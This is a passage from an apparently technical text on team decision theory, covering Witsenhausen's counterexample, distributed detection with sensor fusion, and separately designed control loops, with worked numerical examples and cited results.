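A large change may help even if it is the same for every agent, because a very different shared rule may be better. Small changes to a symmetric local optimum can help only if they differ between agents. Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in certain degenerate games, arbitrarily small changes of this kind can improve such an optimum exactly when the shared rule randomises. They also generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, 100 for each combination. When payoffs were drawn at random, the best shared rule they found was randomised in 36% to 60% of the games, depending on the size. The best shared rule they found was never randomised in games where the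 highest payoffs always came from all players choosing the same action.

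## Witsenhausen's counterexample and the difficulty of joint design

Hans Witsenhausen's problem of 1968 has linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and normally distributed noise, but its information structure is not partially nested. Control theorists call it a counterexample because it disproved the idea that linear rules are always best for such problems. It has only two components, each acting once, yet nobody has found an exact solution for the parameter values that researchers study most.

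### The problem

A quantity x₀ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Component 1 sees x₀ exactly and adds a correction u₁, which changes the quantity to x₁ = x₀ + u₁. Component 2 sees only y = x₁ + n, where the noise n is normal with variance 1. It subtracts u₂ and leaves x₂ = x₁ − u₂. The designer chooses both rules to minimise

k²E[u₁²] + E[x₂²].

The number k determines how heavily component 1's corrections are penalized. Component 2 can act without penalty, but it can't observe exactly what it has to cancel.

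A single decision-maker with a memory could reduce the cost to zero by doing nothing at the first step and subtracting x₀ at the second. Component 2 cannot do this, because it is never given x₀. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) explains that, for the same reason, designers cannot use dynamic programming, the standard method of working backwards from the last step.

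Most numerical work uses k = 0.2 and σ = 5, which this section calls the benchmark. If component 1 cancels x₀ completely, the cost is 0.04 × 25 = 1. If it does nothing, component 2's best estimate of x₀ leaves an error of 25/26, or about 0.9615.

### Linear rules that neither designer can improve

Suppose component 1 multiplies the state by t, so x₁ = t·x₀, and component 2 subtracts b·y. For a given t, x₁ is normal, so the best estimate of it from y is linear, with

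b = 25t²/(1 + 25t²).

For a given b, component 1 should pick the x₁ that minimises 0.04(x₁ − x₀)² + (1 − b)²x₁² + b². This is quadratic in x₁, and the solution is again linear, with

t = 0.04/(0.04 + (1 − b)²).

So the best reply to a linear rule is linear, even when the designer may choose any rule at all. Three pairs satisfy both equations, and each is therefore a part-by-part optimum:

| t | b | Cost of corrections | Remaining error | Total |
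|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.9183 | 0.0417 | 0.9600 |
| 0.303 | 0.697 | 0.4855 | 0.6968 | 1.1823 |
| 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |

Zhu and Başar (2026) prove in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that the first and last pairs are the best linear ones whenever kσ = 1 and k is below one half, and that each has a cost of 1 − k². At the benchmark, this is only 0.16% lower than the cost of leaving component 1 idle. The middle pair has a higher cost than leaving component 1 idle, but neither designer can reduce that cost by changing one component alone.

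In the first pair, component 1 makes nearly all of the correction, and in the last pair component 2 does. Designers who work separately could each expect the other's component to make the correction. Component 1 would then use t = 0.958 and component 2 would use b = 0.042, for a total cost of about 21.

### Signalling through the state

A much better pair of rules uses only two values. Component 1 moves x₀ to 4 if x₀ is positive and to −4 if x₀ is negative. Component 2 subtracts 4 if y is positive and −4 if y is negative.

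The corrections are quite small because x₀ is already about 4 from zero on average. The mean squared correction is 9.08, which adds 0.363 to the total. Component 2 leaves an error only if the noise exceeds 4 in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in 100,000. Its errors add only 0.002, so the total is about 0.365.

This is signalling, because component 1 moves the state partly to make it easier for component 2 to recognise. The signal is useful only if component 2 has the matching rule. Combining the two-value rules with the linear pair in the last row of the table above gives these costs:

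| | Component 2 subtracts 0.958·y | Component 2 subtracts 4 or −4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Component 1 multiplies by 0.958** | 0.96 | 9.02 |
| **Component 1 moves the state to 4 or −4** | 1.31 | 0.37 |

Changing only component 1's rule raises the cost from 0.96 to 1.31, because producing the signal adds cost and component 2 does not use it. Changing only component 2's rule is much worse, because component 2 then treats every state as 4 or −4 when the state could have any value. A team that starts from the linear pair has to change both rules at once to benefit. Designers who take turns, as in the two-reading example, will never leave the linear rules.

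With more values, component 1 can make smaller corrections. Suppose the values are −10, −3.3, 3.3 and 10, and component 1 always moves the state to the nearest one. If x₀ is 5, component 1 moves it to 3.3 at a cost of 0.04 × 1.7², or about 0.12. If component 2 then reads 4.1, it picks 3.3 as the nearest value and subtracts it, leaving zero. On average, the corrections cost 0.154 and component 2's errors add 0.035, for a total of 0.189. Adding many more values within the same range would not help, because component 2 would confuse neighbouring values too often.

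### How low the cost can go

Witsenhausen's own two-value rule moved the state to σ or −σ. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, recalculated its benchmark cost as 0.404253. Zhu and Başar found that the best choice of two values lowers this to about 0.3648. Later computer searches found better rules, shaped like staircases with slightly sloped steps. On a sloped step, component 1 moves the state most of the way to a recognisable value, which takes less correction than moving it all the way and adds little error. By 2011, such a search had reached a cost of 0.16692462.

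In *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (2019), Tseng reached 0.166897 and described the resulting rules as very close to the best known, which date from 2017. The solver stores each rule as a list of actions, one for each of thousands of sampled observations, and improves one component at a time. Small adjustments alone are slow and can leave a ragged rule, so the solver also tries giving each observation the action currently assigned to a nearby one. This lets an observation jump from one step of the staircase to the next.

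These figures are all upper limits on the optimal cost. Grover, Park and Sahai (2010), in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, derive a lower limit by treating the state as a message sent through a noisy channel. Suppose component 1's corrections have a mean square of P. The root-mean-square size of x₁ is then at most 5 + √P at the benchmark. Information theory limits how much a signal of that size can reveal through the noise, so no estimate of x₀ from y can have a mean squared error below

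κ = 25/((5 + √P)² + 1).

The root-mean-square distance between x₀ and x₁ is √P. If P were small and component 2 could estimate x₁ very accurately, its estimate would also be closer to x₀ than the limit set by κ. The error in estimating x₁ is therefore at least (√κ − √P)² when √κ exceeds √P. Adding the penalty 0.04P and choosing the P that minimizes the sum gives a lower bound of about 0.028 on the total. Grover and colleagues refined the argument and raised the bound to about 0.03.

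The optimal cost at the benchmark is therefore between about 0.03 and 0.1669. One decision-maker with all the information would have a cost of zero, so the loss from distributed information is in the same range. The best linear pair has a cost of 0.96, of which at least 0.79 comes from the choice of rules. Designers who work separately, each assuming that the other will use a linear rule, lose at least this much compared with the best joint design.

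### Where linear rules stop being optimal

Linear rules are optimal for some versions of Witsenhausen's problem. Lu and Li proved exactly which ones, using an AI model to help expand their arguments into detailed derivations. If σ is at most 1/2, a pair of linear rules is optimal for every positive k. For larger σ, it is optimal only if k reaches a threshold, which rises with σ and approaches 2. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, almost ten times the benchmark's k.

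Part of the proof assumes, for contradiction, that component 1's best rule becomes roughly proportional to x₀ far from zero. The designers could then change both rules for the rare states above some large number T, so that component 1 moves them all to a single value slightly above T and component 2 recognises that value. Most of these states are only just above T, so the corrections are small compared with T, and component 2's error for them almost disappears. Below the threshold, this change lowers the total cost when T is large enough, so the best rule cannot become roughly proportional to x₀ far from zero.

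It follows that, below the threshold, the ratio of x₁ to x₀ under the best rule does not approach a limit as x₀ grows. Lu and Li prove that this rules out a broad class of exact descriptions of the rule, including every finite formula made from arithmetic, roots, exponentials and logarithms, even if it is defined in finitely many pieces. Simple rules may still come very close to the optimal cost, because very large states are rare.

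For the same reason, a linear pair may be nearly optimal just below the threshold. Lu and Li searched numerically at 106 combinations of k and σ where nonlinear rules are optimal, and found a measurable improvement over the best linear pair at only 39.

### A gap without limit, and rules that stay close

Mitter and Sahai proved in 1999 that, for parameter values other than the benchmark's, the cost of the best linear pair can exceed that of a nonlinear pair by an arbitrarily large factor. If kσ stays at 1 while σ grows, the best linear cost, 1 − k², approaches 1. In a nonlinear pair, component 1 can move the state to the nearest of many evenly spaced values, a distance d apart. The mean squared correction is about d²/12, so the corrections add about k²d²/12 to the cost. Component 2 picks the wrong value only if the noise exceeds d/2. If d grows slowly while k shrinks, both parts of the cost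 approach zero.

Grover and colleagues give an example with k = 0.01 and σ = 500, where the best linear rule has a cost close to 1. With evenly spaced values 9.92 apart, the corrections add about 0.00082 to the cost and component 2's errors add about 0.00007, so the total is over a thousand times lower than the linear rule's. Their lower bound on the cost of any rule in this case is 0.000317, so the evenly spaced rule's cost is less than three times the optimum.

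A designer can provably stay within a constant factor of the optimum for all values of k and σ by choosing the best of three options. Component 1 can move the state to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values, or it can use one of two linear rules, which cancel the state or leave it alone. The written proof gives a factor of 100, and a numerical calculation reduces it to less than 8. The result extends to states that are lists of numbers, for which Component 1 moves the state to the nearest point of a lattice, a regular grid in several dimensions. The proven factor is below 1,600 for lists of any length, although more elaborate rules come within a factor of 1.3 for very long lists.

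Designers can therefore avoid the worst losses without finding the exact solution, but they need to consider rules in which one component signals to another, and to give both components the same list of values.

Longer chains of components create further choices. Zhu and Başar study three components in a row, where the middle one reads a noisy state and adjusts it for the third. They restrict the first two to linear rules and use numbers similar to the benchmark's. Their search found three local minima. In one, the first component makes almost all the corrections, and in another the last component does. Both have a cost of about 0.958. In the third, the first two components share the corrections, which lowers the cost to about 0.901. Sharing is the best of the three only when the variance of the initial state is between about 21.9 and 28.2. At either limit, the best multipliers jump to quite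 different values, so a small change in the specification can require new rules for several components at once.

### How much the example shows

Control theorists disagree about how far to generalise from Witsenhausen's problem. One limit is the form of its cost function. Lu and Li recount that Bansal and Başar proved, for a family of similar two-component problems, that linear rules are optimal when the cost function contains no product of the two decisions. Witsenhausen's contains one, because expanding (x₀ + u₁ − u₂)² gives the term −2u₁u₂.

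Linear rules are optimal in the previous section's noisy-channel problem, where component 2 has to estimate x, which component 1 cannot change. In Witsenhausen's problem, component 2 has to estimate x₁, and component 1 can make x₁ easier to estimate by moving it. Nonlinear rules do better here because component 1's action changes both the message and the quantity that component 2 must cancel; signalling alone would not make them better.

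Another objection is to Witsenhausen's use of average cost. Grover and colleagues describe a result by Michael Rotkowitz, who judged rules by their worst ratio of cost to disturbance size over all possible initial states and noise. By this standard, linear rules are optimal and easy to find. The control theorist John Doyle then asked whether Witsenhausen's version, which is harder to solve and assumes more about the disturbances, was relevant at all.

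Grover and colleagues reply that engineers usually know roughly how large the noise is, and that ignoring this knowledge can lead to a high cost. They add that a limit on the noise restores the advantage of nonlinear rules, even if the worst possible state and noise always occur together. For example, let k be 0.2, and suppose that the noise never exceeds 1 in size and the state never exceeds 6. The best linear pair has a worst-case cost of 1. If component 1 moves the state to the nearest of several values spaced slightly more than 2 apart, component 2 can always tell which value was chosen. Component 1 never moves the state by much more than 1, so the worst-case cost is only slightly above 0.04.

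This reply seems convincing for systems with well-understood sensors. It is less convincing where designers cannot put any limit on the noise, because they then cannot tell how far apart the values need to be.

A more practical objection is that a real system would let the components communicate directly. With a perfect and instantaneous channel, component 1 could send x₀, and the problem would disappear. Rotkowitz and Lall proved that sufficiently good channels also make linear rules optimal in a much larger class of problems. But Grover and colleagues cite work by Nuno Martins on imperfect channels, where nonlinear rules can still beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor at any signal-to-noise ratio.

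For example, suppose a side channel gives component 2 a second reading of the benchmark state, as noisy as the first. The best linear rules then have a cost of about 0.49, while the four-value rule has a cost of 0.189 without using the side channel. Linear rules use the channel poorly because they mostly repeat the approximate size of the state, which component 2 can already see. A better message would contain the details that the noise hides, but both components would again need matching nonlinear rules.

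These arguments narrow the range of systems the example applies to. Designers who can add a nearly perfect channel should probably do so, because it removes the need for signalling through the state. The example remains relevant where communication is slow, noisy or expensive and one component's actions change the situation another faces.

### The complexity of joint design

Complexity theory shows that related problems are also hard. In a discrete version, the observations and actions take finitely many values, and each rule is a table. Grover and colleagues report that such problems are NP-complete if the probabilities can be arbitrary, not just those of a normal distribution. As with the general static team problem, no known method solves every case quickly, although a computer can quickly check whether a proposed pair of rules meets a given cost limit.

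If x₀ and x₁ can each take 20 values, for example, component 1 has 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, possible rules. Component 2's rule is easy to find because its best action is always the average value of x₁ given what it has observed.

A problem may have structure that makes the search much smaller. Suppose the 20 values of x₀ are equally likely, and a rule moves the larger of two states to the smaller destination. Swapping the two destinations leaves component 2's task unchanged and never increases the total penalty for the corrections. The designer therefore needs to consider only the about 7 × 10¹⁰ rules that keep the states in order.

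Joint design is harder still for teams that act repeatedly. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy for a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, even with two agents and a horizon no longer than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It is proven that no algorithm can solve every case of a NEXP-complete problem in polynomial time, whereas the hardness of NP-complete problems depends on the unproven belief that P and NP are different.

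The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to fill a huge square grid using a few types of tile, with rules about which types may lie next to each other. In the team problem, the environment gives each of two agents the position of one square, one binary digit at a time, and each agent must name a type of tile for its square. They must name the same type if they have the same square, and types that may lie next to each other if their squares are neighbours. Neither agent knows which square the other received, so the team can be certain of success only if both follow the same correct tiling of the whole grid.

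With 20 binary digits, an agent can receive any of about a million squares. The designer has to solve a puzzle of that size, even though the team problem takes only a few dozen steps to run. The design is difficult because each agent's action must fit everything the other agent might have seen. A single agent that saw both positions would only need to name two compatible tiles.

These theorems describe how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with the size of the problem. They do not show that a particular system is hard to design, and many practical systems have structure that the hardest cases lack, such as partial nesting or a large amount of common information. The theorems also concern exact solutions, whereas in Witsenhausen's problem a designer can get within a factor of 8 of the optimum by comparing a few simple rules.

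Designers can sometimes check how good an approximate solution is even if they cannot find the best one. *A Convex Information Relaxation for Constrained Decentralized Control Design Problems* (2017) gives an efficient way to calculate a limit on how well any set of rules can perform, for a class of problems with several subsystems and many time steps. If a proposed set of rules comes close to this limit, the designer knows that little improvement is possible.

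The difficulty of finding the best joint design is not an argument for designing the components separately, because a joint designer can always fall back on the separately chosen rules. A difficult search may take a lot of computing time, but it need not make the system worse.

The theorems rule out a general tool that quickly finds the best joint design for every system, so joint training can miss the best rules. If joint and separate training both reached the linear pair with a cost of 0.96 at Witsenhausen's benchmark, experimenters would measure no loss from separate design, although the true loss would be at least 0.79.

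## Combining the verdicts of several detectors

In distributed detection, several sensors observe the same unknown condition, such as whether an aircraft is present. Each sends a short message to a combiner, which makes the final decision. This is the problem in team theory closest to an ensemble of classifiers. The sensors cannot change the condition they observe, which removes the main difficulty of Witsenhausen's problem.

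*Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) was the first paper to treat detection as a team problem. It started a decade of research on radar networks, which had to compress their data because sending it was expensive at the time.

### A threshold for each sensor

Suppose each sensor can send only one bit, by either firing to report a signal or staying silent. The likelihood ratio L(y) of a reading y is the probability of that reading when a signal is present, divided by its probability when there is none. Readings are conditionally independent if, once we know whether a signal is present, one sensor's reading gives no further information about another's. Tenney and Sandell proved that, under this condition, each sensor should fire when the likelihood ratio of its reading exceeds a threshold. They considered two sensors and a cost that depends directly on the two verdicts.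 According to Tsitsiklis's *Decentralized Detection*, their proof contained the essential steps for extending the result to more sensors, longer messages and a combiner.

The thresholds are coupled, as deriving them for two sensors shows. Suppose an alarm requires both sensors to fire, a signal is present half the time, and we want to make as few errors as possible. Let Fᵢ be the probability that sensor i fires when there is no signal, and Dᵢ the probability that it fires when there is one.

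With sensor 2's rule fixed, sensor 1's verdict matters only when sensor 2 fires. If sensor 1 fires at the reading y₁, false alarms increase in proportion to f₀(y₁)·F₂, where f₀ is the probability density of the reading without a signal. If it stays silent, misses increase in proportion to f₁(y₁)·D₂, where f₁ is the density with a signal. Multiplying the probabilities in this way requires conditional independence. Sensor 1 should therefore fire when

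L(y₁) > F₂/D₂,

and by the same argument sensor 2 should fire when

L(y₂) > F₁/D₁.

A sensor working alone would use a threshold of 1. In a pair, sensor 1's threshold is F₂/D₂, which is below 1 whenever sensor 2 is better than chance. Sensor 1 should therefore fire more readily than it would alone, because sensor 2 blocks many of its false alarms.

If instead either sensor can set off the alarm, sensor 1's verdict matters only when sensor 2 does not fire. Sensor 1's threshold becomes (1 − F₂)/(1 − D₂), which is above 1, so sensor 1 should fire less readily than it would alone.

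A sensible combiner raises the alarm when both sensors fire and does nothing when neither does, so its designer only has to decide what it does when they disagree. *Distributed Detector Systems as a Problem in Optimization with Nonlinear Constraints* (Blankenbecler and Kantor, 1987) allows the combiner to raise the alarm with some probability in each case of disagreement. The expected loss is linear in each of these probabilities, so some fixed choice is always at least as good as a random one.

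### Two sensors and one signal

Suppose a quantity is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each of two sensors reads it with independent normal noise of variance 1. The likelihood ratio for a reading y is e^(y − 1/2), so a sensor working alone should report 1 when y exceeds 0.5. It is wrong with probability 0.3085.

If two such sensors must both fire to raise an alarm, false alarms fall to 0.3085² = 0.095, but misses rise to 1 − 0.6915² = 0.522. The average of the two is still 0.3085, so adding the second sensor does not reduce the error. No other combiner would do better, because when these sensors disagree, their verdicts are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. Always following sensor 1 gives the same error.

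For readings instead of likelihood ratios, the coupled conditions are

t₁ = 1/2 + ln(F₂/D₂) and t₂ = 1/2 + ln(F₁/D₁).

If both detectors use the same threshold, the solution is a threshold of about −0.01. Rounding it to 0 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.25, a miss rate of 0.292 and an error of 0.271. Irving and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Some properties of optimal thresholds in decentralized detection*, prove that two sensors of this kind can use the same rule without increasing the error, so this is also the best joint design. A decision-maker who saw both readings would compare their sum with 1 and have an error of 0.240. Distributing the information therefore adds about 0.031 to the error, and designing the detectors separately adds about 0.037.

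The problem is symmetric, so a combiner that raises the alarm when either sensor fires can do equally well, but it needs thresholds near 1:

| Thresholds | Error if both must fire | Error if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.271 | 0.388 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.388 | 0.271 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.329 | 0.329 |

Sensors tuned for one combiner but connected to the other do much worse than a single sensor. In the last row, two designers both know the whole problem but assume different combiners, and even a combiner fitted afterwards to their sensors cannot get below 0.329.

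A sensor with a threshold of 0 has an error of 0.329 when used alone, so each detector in the best pair is less accurate on its own than it could be. For this reason, Tsitsiklis warns against reading the messages as tentative decisions. A buyer who picked the two detectors that are most accurate on their own would choose thresholds of 0.5 and gain nothing from the second detector.

Designers do well here if they tell each other their thresholds and take turns readjusting them. If both start at 0.5, the first readjustment lowers the error from 0.309 to 0.283, the second to 0.274 and the third to 0.272. The exact values are not critical either, since moving both thresholds from 0 to 0.2 raises the error only to 0.278. Tsitsiklis reports that moderate threshold changes generally have little effect in numerical experiments.

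### When thresholds chosen alone are good enough

With three sensors and a majority vote, a sensor's verdict matters only when the other two disagree. If all thresholds are 0.5, disagreement is equally likely whether or not there is a signal, so 0.5 remains the best threshold for each sensor. The thresholds that designers would choose for each sensor alone are therefore a part-by-part optimum, with an error of 0.227. Adding a fourth sensor at 0.5 leaves the error unchanged, because it can turn a majority into a tie but can't reverse it.

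In another version of the two-sensor system, sensor 1 sends its bit directly to sensor 2, which makes the final decision using that bit and its own full reading. Sensor 2 should then use a threshold of −0.31 if sensor 1 fired and 1.31 if it did not. The error is 0.258, and 0.5 is again the best threshold for sensor 1 given sensor 2's rule. One designer can tune sensor 1 as if it were alone, and another can then fit sensor 2 to it.

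Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, explain that for two sensors this serial arrangement is always at least as good as a separate combiner, since sensor 2 could imitate the combiner. Long chains are less attractive because delays add up, one broken link does great damage, and with many sensors the error falls much more slowly than with a central combiner.

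### Identical sensors that need different rules

Even sensors of the same quality should sometimes use different thresholds. Tenney and Sandell's original example, as Tsitsiklis recounts it, has a penalty of 0 if both verdicts are right, 1 if one is wrong and a very large number if both are wrong. The sensors should then almost always give different verdicts, so that at least one is right, and this requires different thresholds.

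That example depends on an unusual cost. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, gives one in which only the combiner's errors count. There are two equally likely conditions, and each sensor's reading is 1, 2 or 3 with these probabilities:

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Condition 1** | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0 |
| **Condition 2** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

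Each of two sensors can use rule A, which separates reading 1 from the others, or rule B, which separates reading 3. With the best combiner, the error is 53/225 (0.236) if both sensors use A, 2/9 (0.222) if both use B, and 19/90 (0.211) if one uses each. Reading 3 proves that condition 2 holds, so it helps to have one sensor report it. The other sensor provides more evidence in ordinary cases by reporting reading 1.

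A designer with only one sensor would choose A, which has an error of 0.267, over B, which has an error of 0.333. Two separate designers would therefore both choose A and lose 0.024 compared with the joint design. Two copies of one program, which must use the same rule, would do best if both used B.

### Large numbers of sensors

Choosing a different threshold for every sensor takes a lot of computation. With ten sensors, calculating the error for just one set of thresholds means adding up 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of messages. If the sensors are identical and share a threshold, only the number that fire matters, so there are only 11 cases. The best combiner then raises the alarm when at least k of the sensors fire, for some k.

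Tsitsiklis proved that identical thresholds are nearly as good as individually chosen ones when there are many identical sensors and two possible conditions. The error falls roughly as e^(−cN) with the number of sensors N, and under mild assumptions a single shared threshold achieves the largest possible c. The theorem concerns only this rate, so it doesn't rule out a shared threshold giving, for example, twice the error of the best individual ones. Tsitsiklis reports that in practice a threshold chosen to maximize c already performs very well with about ten sensors.

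Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007), in *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications*, point out that this allows each sensor to be designed independently, by maximising a local measure. The measure is the Chernoff information, which is the rate c that many copies of the sensor would achieve. In the example with normal noise, the threshold that maximises it is 0.5, the same one a designer would choose for a single sensor. The rate is then 0.079 per sensor, compared with 0.125 for sensors that send their full readings, so matching their performance takes about 1.6 times as many one-bit sensors.

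But the threshold for a single sensor is not always the best one for a large group. Suppose the readings of a fault detector have these probabilities:

| | Low | High | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No fault** | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| **Fault** | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.010 |

A natural rule is for each detector to report whichever condition makes its reading more probable. Under this rule a detector fires at "high" and "extreme", which happens 50% of the time without a fault and 51.1% of the time with one. A combiner needs about 45,000 such detectors to keep both false alarms and misses at 1%. If the detectors fire only at "extreme", one firing is proof of a fault, so 459 detectors can keep misses at 1% with no false alarms. Tsitsiklis uses a similar example to show that errors can fall more slowly under the natural rule, by an arbitrarily large factor, as detectors are added.

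With more than two possible conditions, a single rule shared by all the sensors may not be enough, even in very large groups. Suppose there are three conditions, and each sensor usually reads the true one but sometimes reads either of the others. If every sensor sends one bit reporting whether its reading is 1, the reports cannot help distinguish condition 2 from condition 3. The best arrangement has a third of the sensors report whether they read 1, a third whether they read 2, and a third whether they read 3. Tsitsiklis proved that, in general, M conditions require at most M(M − 1)/2 different rules in the limit of many sensors.

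### Weighting detectors that already exist

Often the detectors already exist and only the combiner remains to be designed. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best combiner for this case. Let Dᵢ be detector i's detection probability and Fᵢ its false-alarm probability. If detector i fires, the combiner adds ln(Dᵢ/Fᵢ) to a total. If it is silent, the combiner adds ln((1 − Dᵢ)/(1 − Fᵢ)), which is negative for a useful detector. If the two conditions are equally likely and both kinds of error are equally serious, the combiner raises the alarm when the total is positive. The formula requires the detectors' verdicts to be independent given the true condition.

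If a strong detector is wrong 5% of the time in either condition and several weak ones are each wrong 20% of the time, the strong detector's verdict has a weight of ln 19 = 2.94 and each weak one's has a weight of ln 4 = 1.39. Two weak detectors together have less weight than the strong one, so the weighted combiner's output always matches the strong detector's verdict and has an error of 5%. A simple majority of all three detectors would have an error of 5.6%. With a third weak detector, the weak ones can outvote the strong one if they all agree, which lowers the weighted combiner's error to 3.2%.

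A detector's two verdicts can also have different weights. If it detects half of all signals and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, firing adds 3.91 to the total log-likelihood ratio, while silence subtracts only 0.68. A majority vote would weight them equally. Requiring every detector to fire, or acting when any one does, can be much worse in a large group. With ten of the earlier sensors at a threshold of 0.5, all ten fire for only 2.5% of signals, and at least one fires in 97.5% of cases without a signal. Viswanathan and Varshney report that both rules remain suboptimal for large numbers of sensors.

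The weights depend on error rates that the combiner's designer may not know. Atteson, Schrier and colleagues, in *Distributed decision-making with learning threshold elements*, adjust the weights with a simple update rule as the system runs. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* describes a method for cases where the correct answers aren't known. It counts how often each detector agrees with the combined verdict of the others. This seems risky if the detectors often make the same mistakes, because the method would count a shared mistake as a success.

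### Dependent readings and learned classifiers

Without conditional independence, even the threshold rule can fail. In an example from Tsitsiklis, two sensors receive the same reading, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and higher readings are stronger evidence of a signal. If one sensor reports whether the reading is in {1, 2} and the other whether it is in {1, 3}, the combiner can determine the exact reading. Two thresholds can divide the four readings into only three groups. The best rule for the second sensor looks absurd by itself because it groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4.

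The designer must therefore search many more rules. If each sensor has 20 possible readings, there are 21 thresholds per sensor but 2²⁰ (about a million) one-bit rules. *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1985) shows that the problem is NP-hard even with two sensors that send one bit each, so it belongs with the hard design problems of the previous section.

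Dependence also makes the weights wrong. Suppose the three weak detectors in the earlier example are copies that always make the same mistakes. They still outvote the strong detector, so the system's error is 20%, compared with 5% for the strong detector alone. Kam, Zhu and Gray (1992), in *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derive the correct combiner for dependent verdicts, but it requires the correlations within every group of two or more detectors. For ten detectors, that is 1,013 numbers for each condition.

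Learned classifiers often violate conditional independence. Chamberland and Veeravalli consider this assumption reasonable when errors come from the limited accuracy of each sensor, but not when the observed process is itself random or outside noise affects the sensors. Classifiers in an ensemble often read the same input, so a blurred photograph or an ambiguous sentence can mislead all of them. Training on the same examples may also lead them to share mistakes.

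The theory also assumes that the designer knows the probability of every reading under each condition, whereas the builder of a classifier has only a sample of labelled examples. Chamberland and Veeravalli mention methods for designing the sensors' rules directly from such samples. A classifier's error rates can differ from those measured on the sample when users send different inputs, and an attacker may look for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The weights can then be wrong even if the verdicts are independent.

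Most classifiers have an advantage over the sensors in this theory because they can output a score instead of a single bit. If the readings are conditionally independent and each detector sends its exact likelihood ratio, the combiner can multiply the ratios and do as well as if it saw all the readings. In the two-sensor example, the error would be 0.240 and both losses would be zero, even if the designers built each sensor without knowing anything about the other's rule.

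Multiplying the detectors' scores only works if the scores are accurate likelihood ratios and come from independent evidence. Suppose two classifiers rely on the same feature, and each gives a correct likelihood ratio of 4. At even prior odds, the probability of a signal is 80%, but multiplying the two ratios would give 94%.

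## Control loops and safety guarantees designed apart

Unlike the detectors in the previous section, a controller changes the system it measures, and so it also changes what other controllers measure. Controllers that each work well alone can therefore make the whole system unstable when they are connected, so that a small disturbance grows without limit.

### What designers lose by knowing only one subsystem

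Langbort and Delvenne (2010), in *Distributed design methods for linear quadratic control and their limitations*, studied designers who each know the equation for only one subsystem. Their systems change in discrete steps:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + uᵢ(t).

Here xᵢ, a single number, is the state of subsystem i, and uᵢ is its controller's action. The cost is the sum of the squares of all actions and of all states after the first step begins. Designer i knows this cost and the coefficients aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂ and so on, which describe what acts on subsystem i, but no other coefficients. Every controller can measure every state while the system runs, so any loss comes from separate design and none from distributed information.

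A design method is a procedure that turns what the designers know into controllers. Its competitive ratio is the largest possible value, over all systems in the class and all starting states, of

(cost with the method's controllers) / (cost with the best controllers for that system).

A ratio of 1 means the method never loses anything. Langbort and Delvenne proved that the ratio is at least 2 for every method in which the designers do not communicate.

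A chain of three subsystems shows where the factor of two comes from. Farokhi and colleagues use the same argument for a more general class. Subsystem 1 starts at 1 and pushes subsystem 2 by 1 in the first step. In the next step, subsystem 2 pushes subsystem 3 by s times its own state. Designer 2 knows about the push from subsystem 1 but does not know s.

Suppose controller 2 cancels only part of the push and leaves subsystem 2 at some value m. Subsystem 3 then receives a push of sm. The lowest-cost response is to cancel half of it, which costs (sm/2)² for the action and the same for the remaining state, or s²m²/2 in total. Controller 2 could have cancelled the whole first push at a cost of 1. If m is not zero, a large enough s makes s²m²/2 exceed 1 by any factor, so the competitive ratio is infinite. Designer 2 can avoid this only by always cancelling the whole push. But if s is zero, the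 best choice is to cancel half, at a cost of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so always cancelling the whole push costs twice the optimum.

The deadbeat rule meets this requirement. Each controller cancels everything that acts on its subsystem, so uᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ, and every state is zero after one step. Designer i needs only the coefficients they already know. The rule's cost is never more than twice the optimum. If the total push on a subsystem is a, the deadbeat rule has a cost of a² for the first step and zero afterwards. Any other controller that applies u has a cost of at least u² + (a + u)² for the first step, which is never less than a²/2. No method without communication can have a worst-case ratio to the optimum below 2, so none has a better worst case than the deadbeat rule.

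Farokhi and colleagues extended the result to subsystems with several state variables, provided that each subsystem has as many independent actions as state variables. If each unit of action moves the state by at least ε, the deadbeat rule's ratio is 1 + 1/ε². This is 1.25 for strong actuators with ε = 2, and 5 for weak ones with ε = 1/2. The ratio also approaches 1 when the objective penalizes actions much less than errors, because the optimal controller then cancels nearly all of the error too.

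Some designers can do better than the deadbeat rule without any communication. If a subsystem affects no other, its designer can use the ordinary optimal controller for that subsystem, because any part of a push that the controller leaves in place won't affect the others. Farokhi and colleagues proved that this change never raises the control cost and sometimes lowers it, though the worst-case ratio usually stays the same. The ratio falls to 1, meaning separate design loses nothing, when some subsystems only affect others, the rest are only affected, and no subsystem influences its own next state.

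To improve on the deadbeat rule's worst case in general, the designers have to share a lot of their models. In the chain, designer 2 needs the equation for subsystem 3, because that equation contains s, and learning more about subsystem 1 does not help. The same holds whenever one subsystem affects a second and the second affects a third. If three or more subsystems all affect one another, every designer needs the complete model. If even one designer lacks one equation, the worst-case ratio returns to at least 1 + 1/ε².

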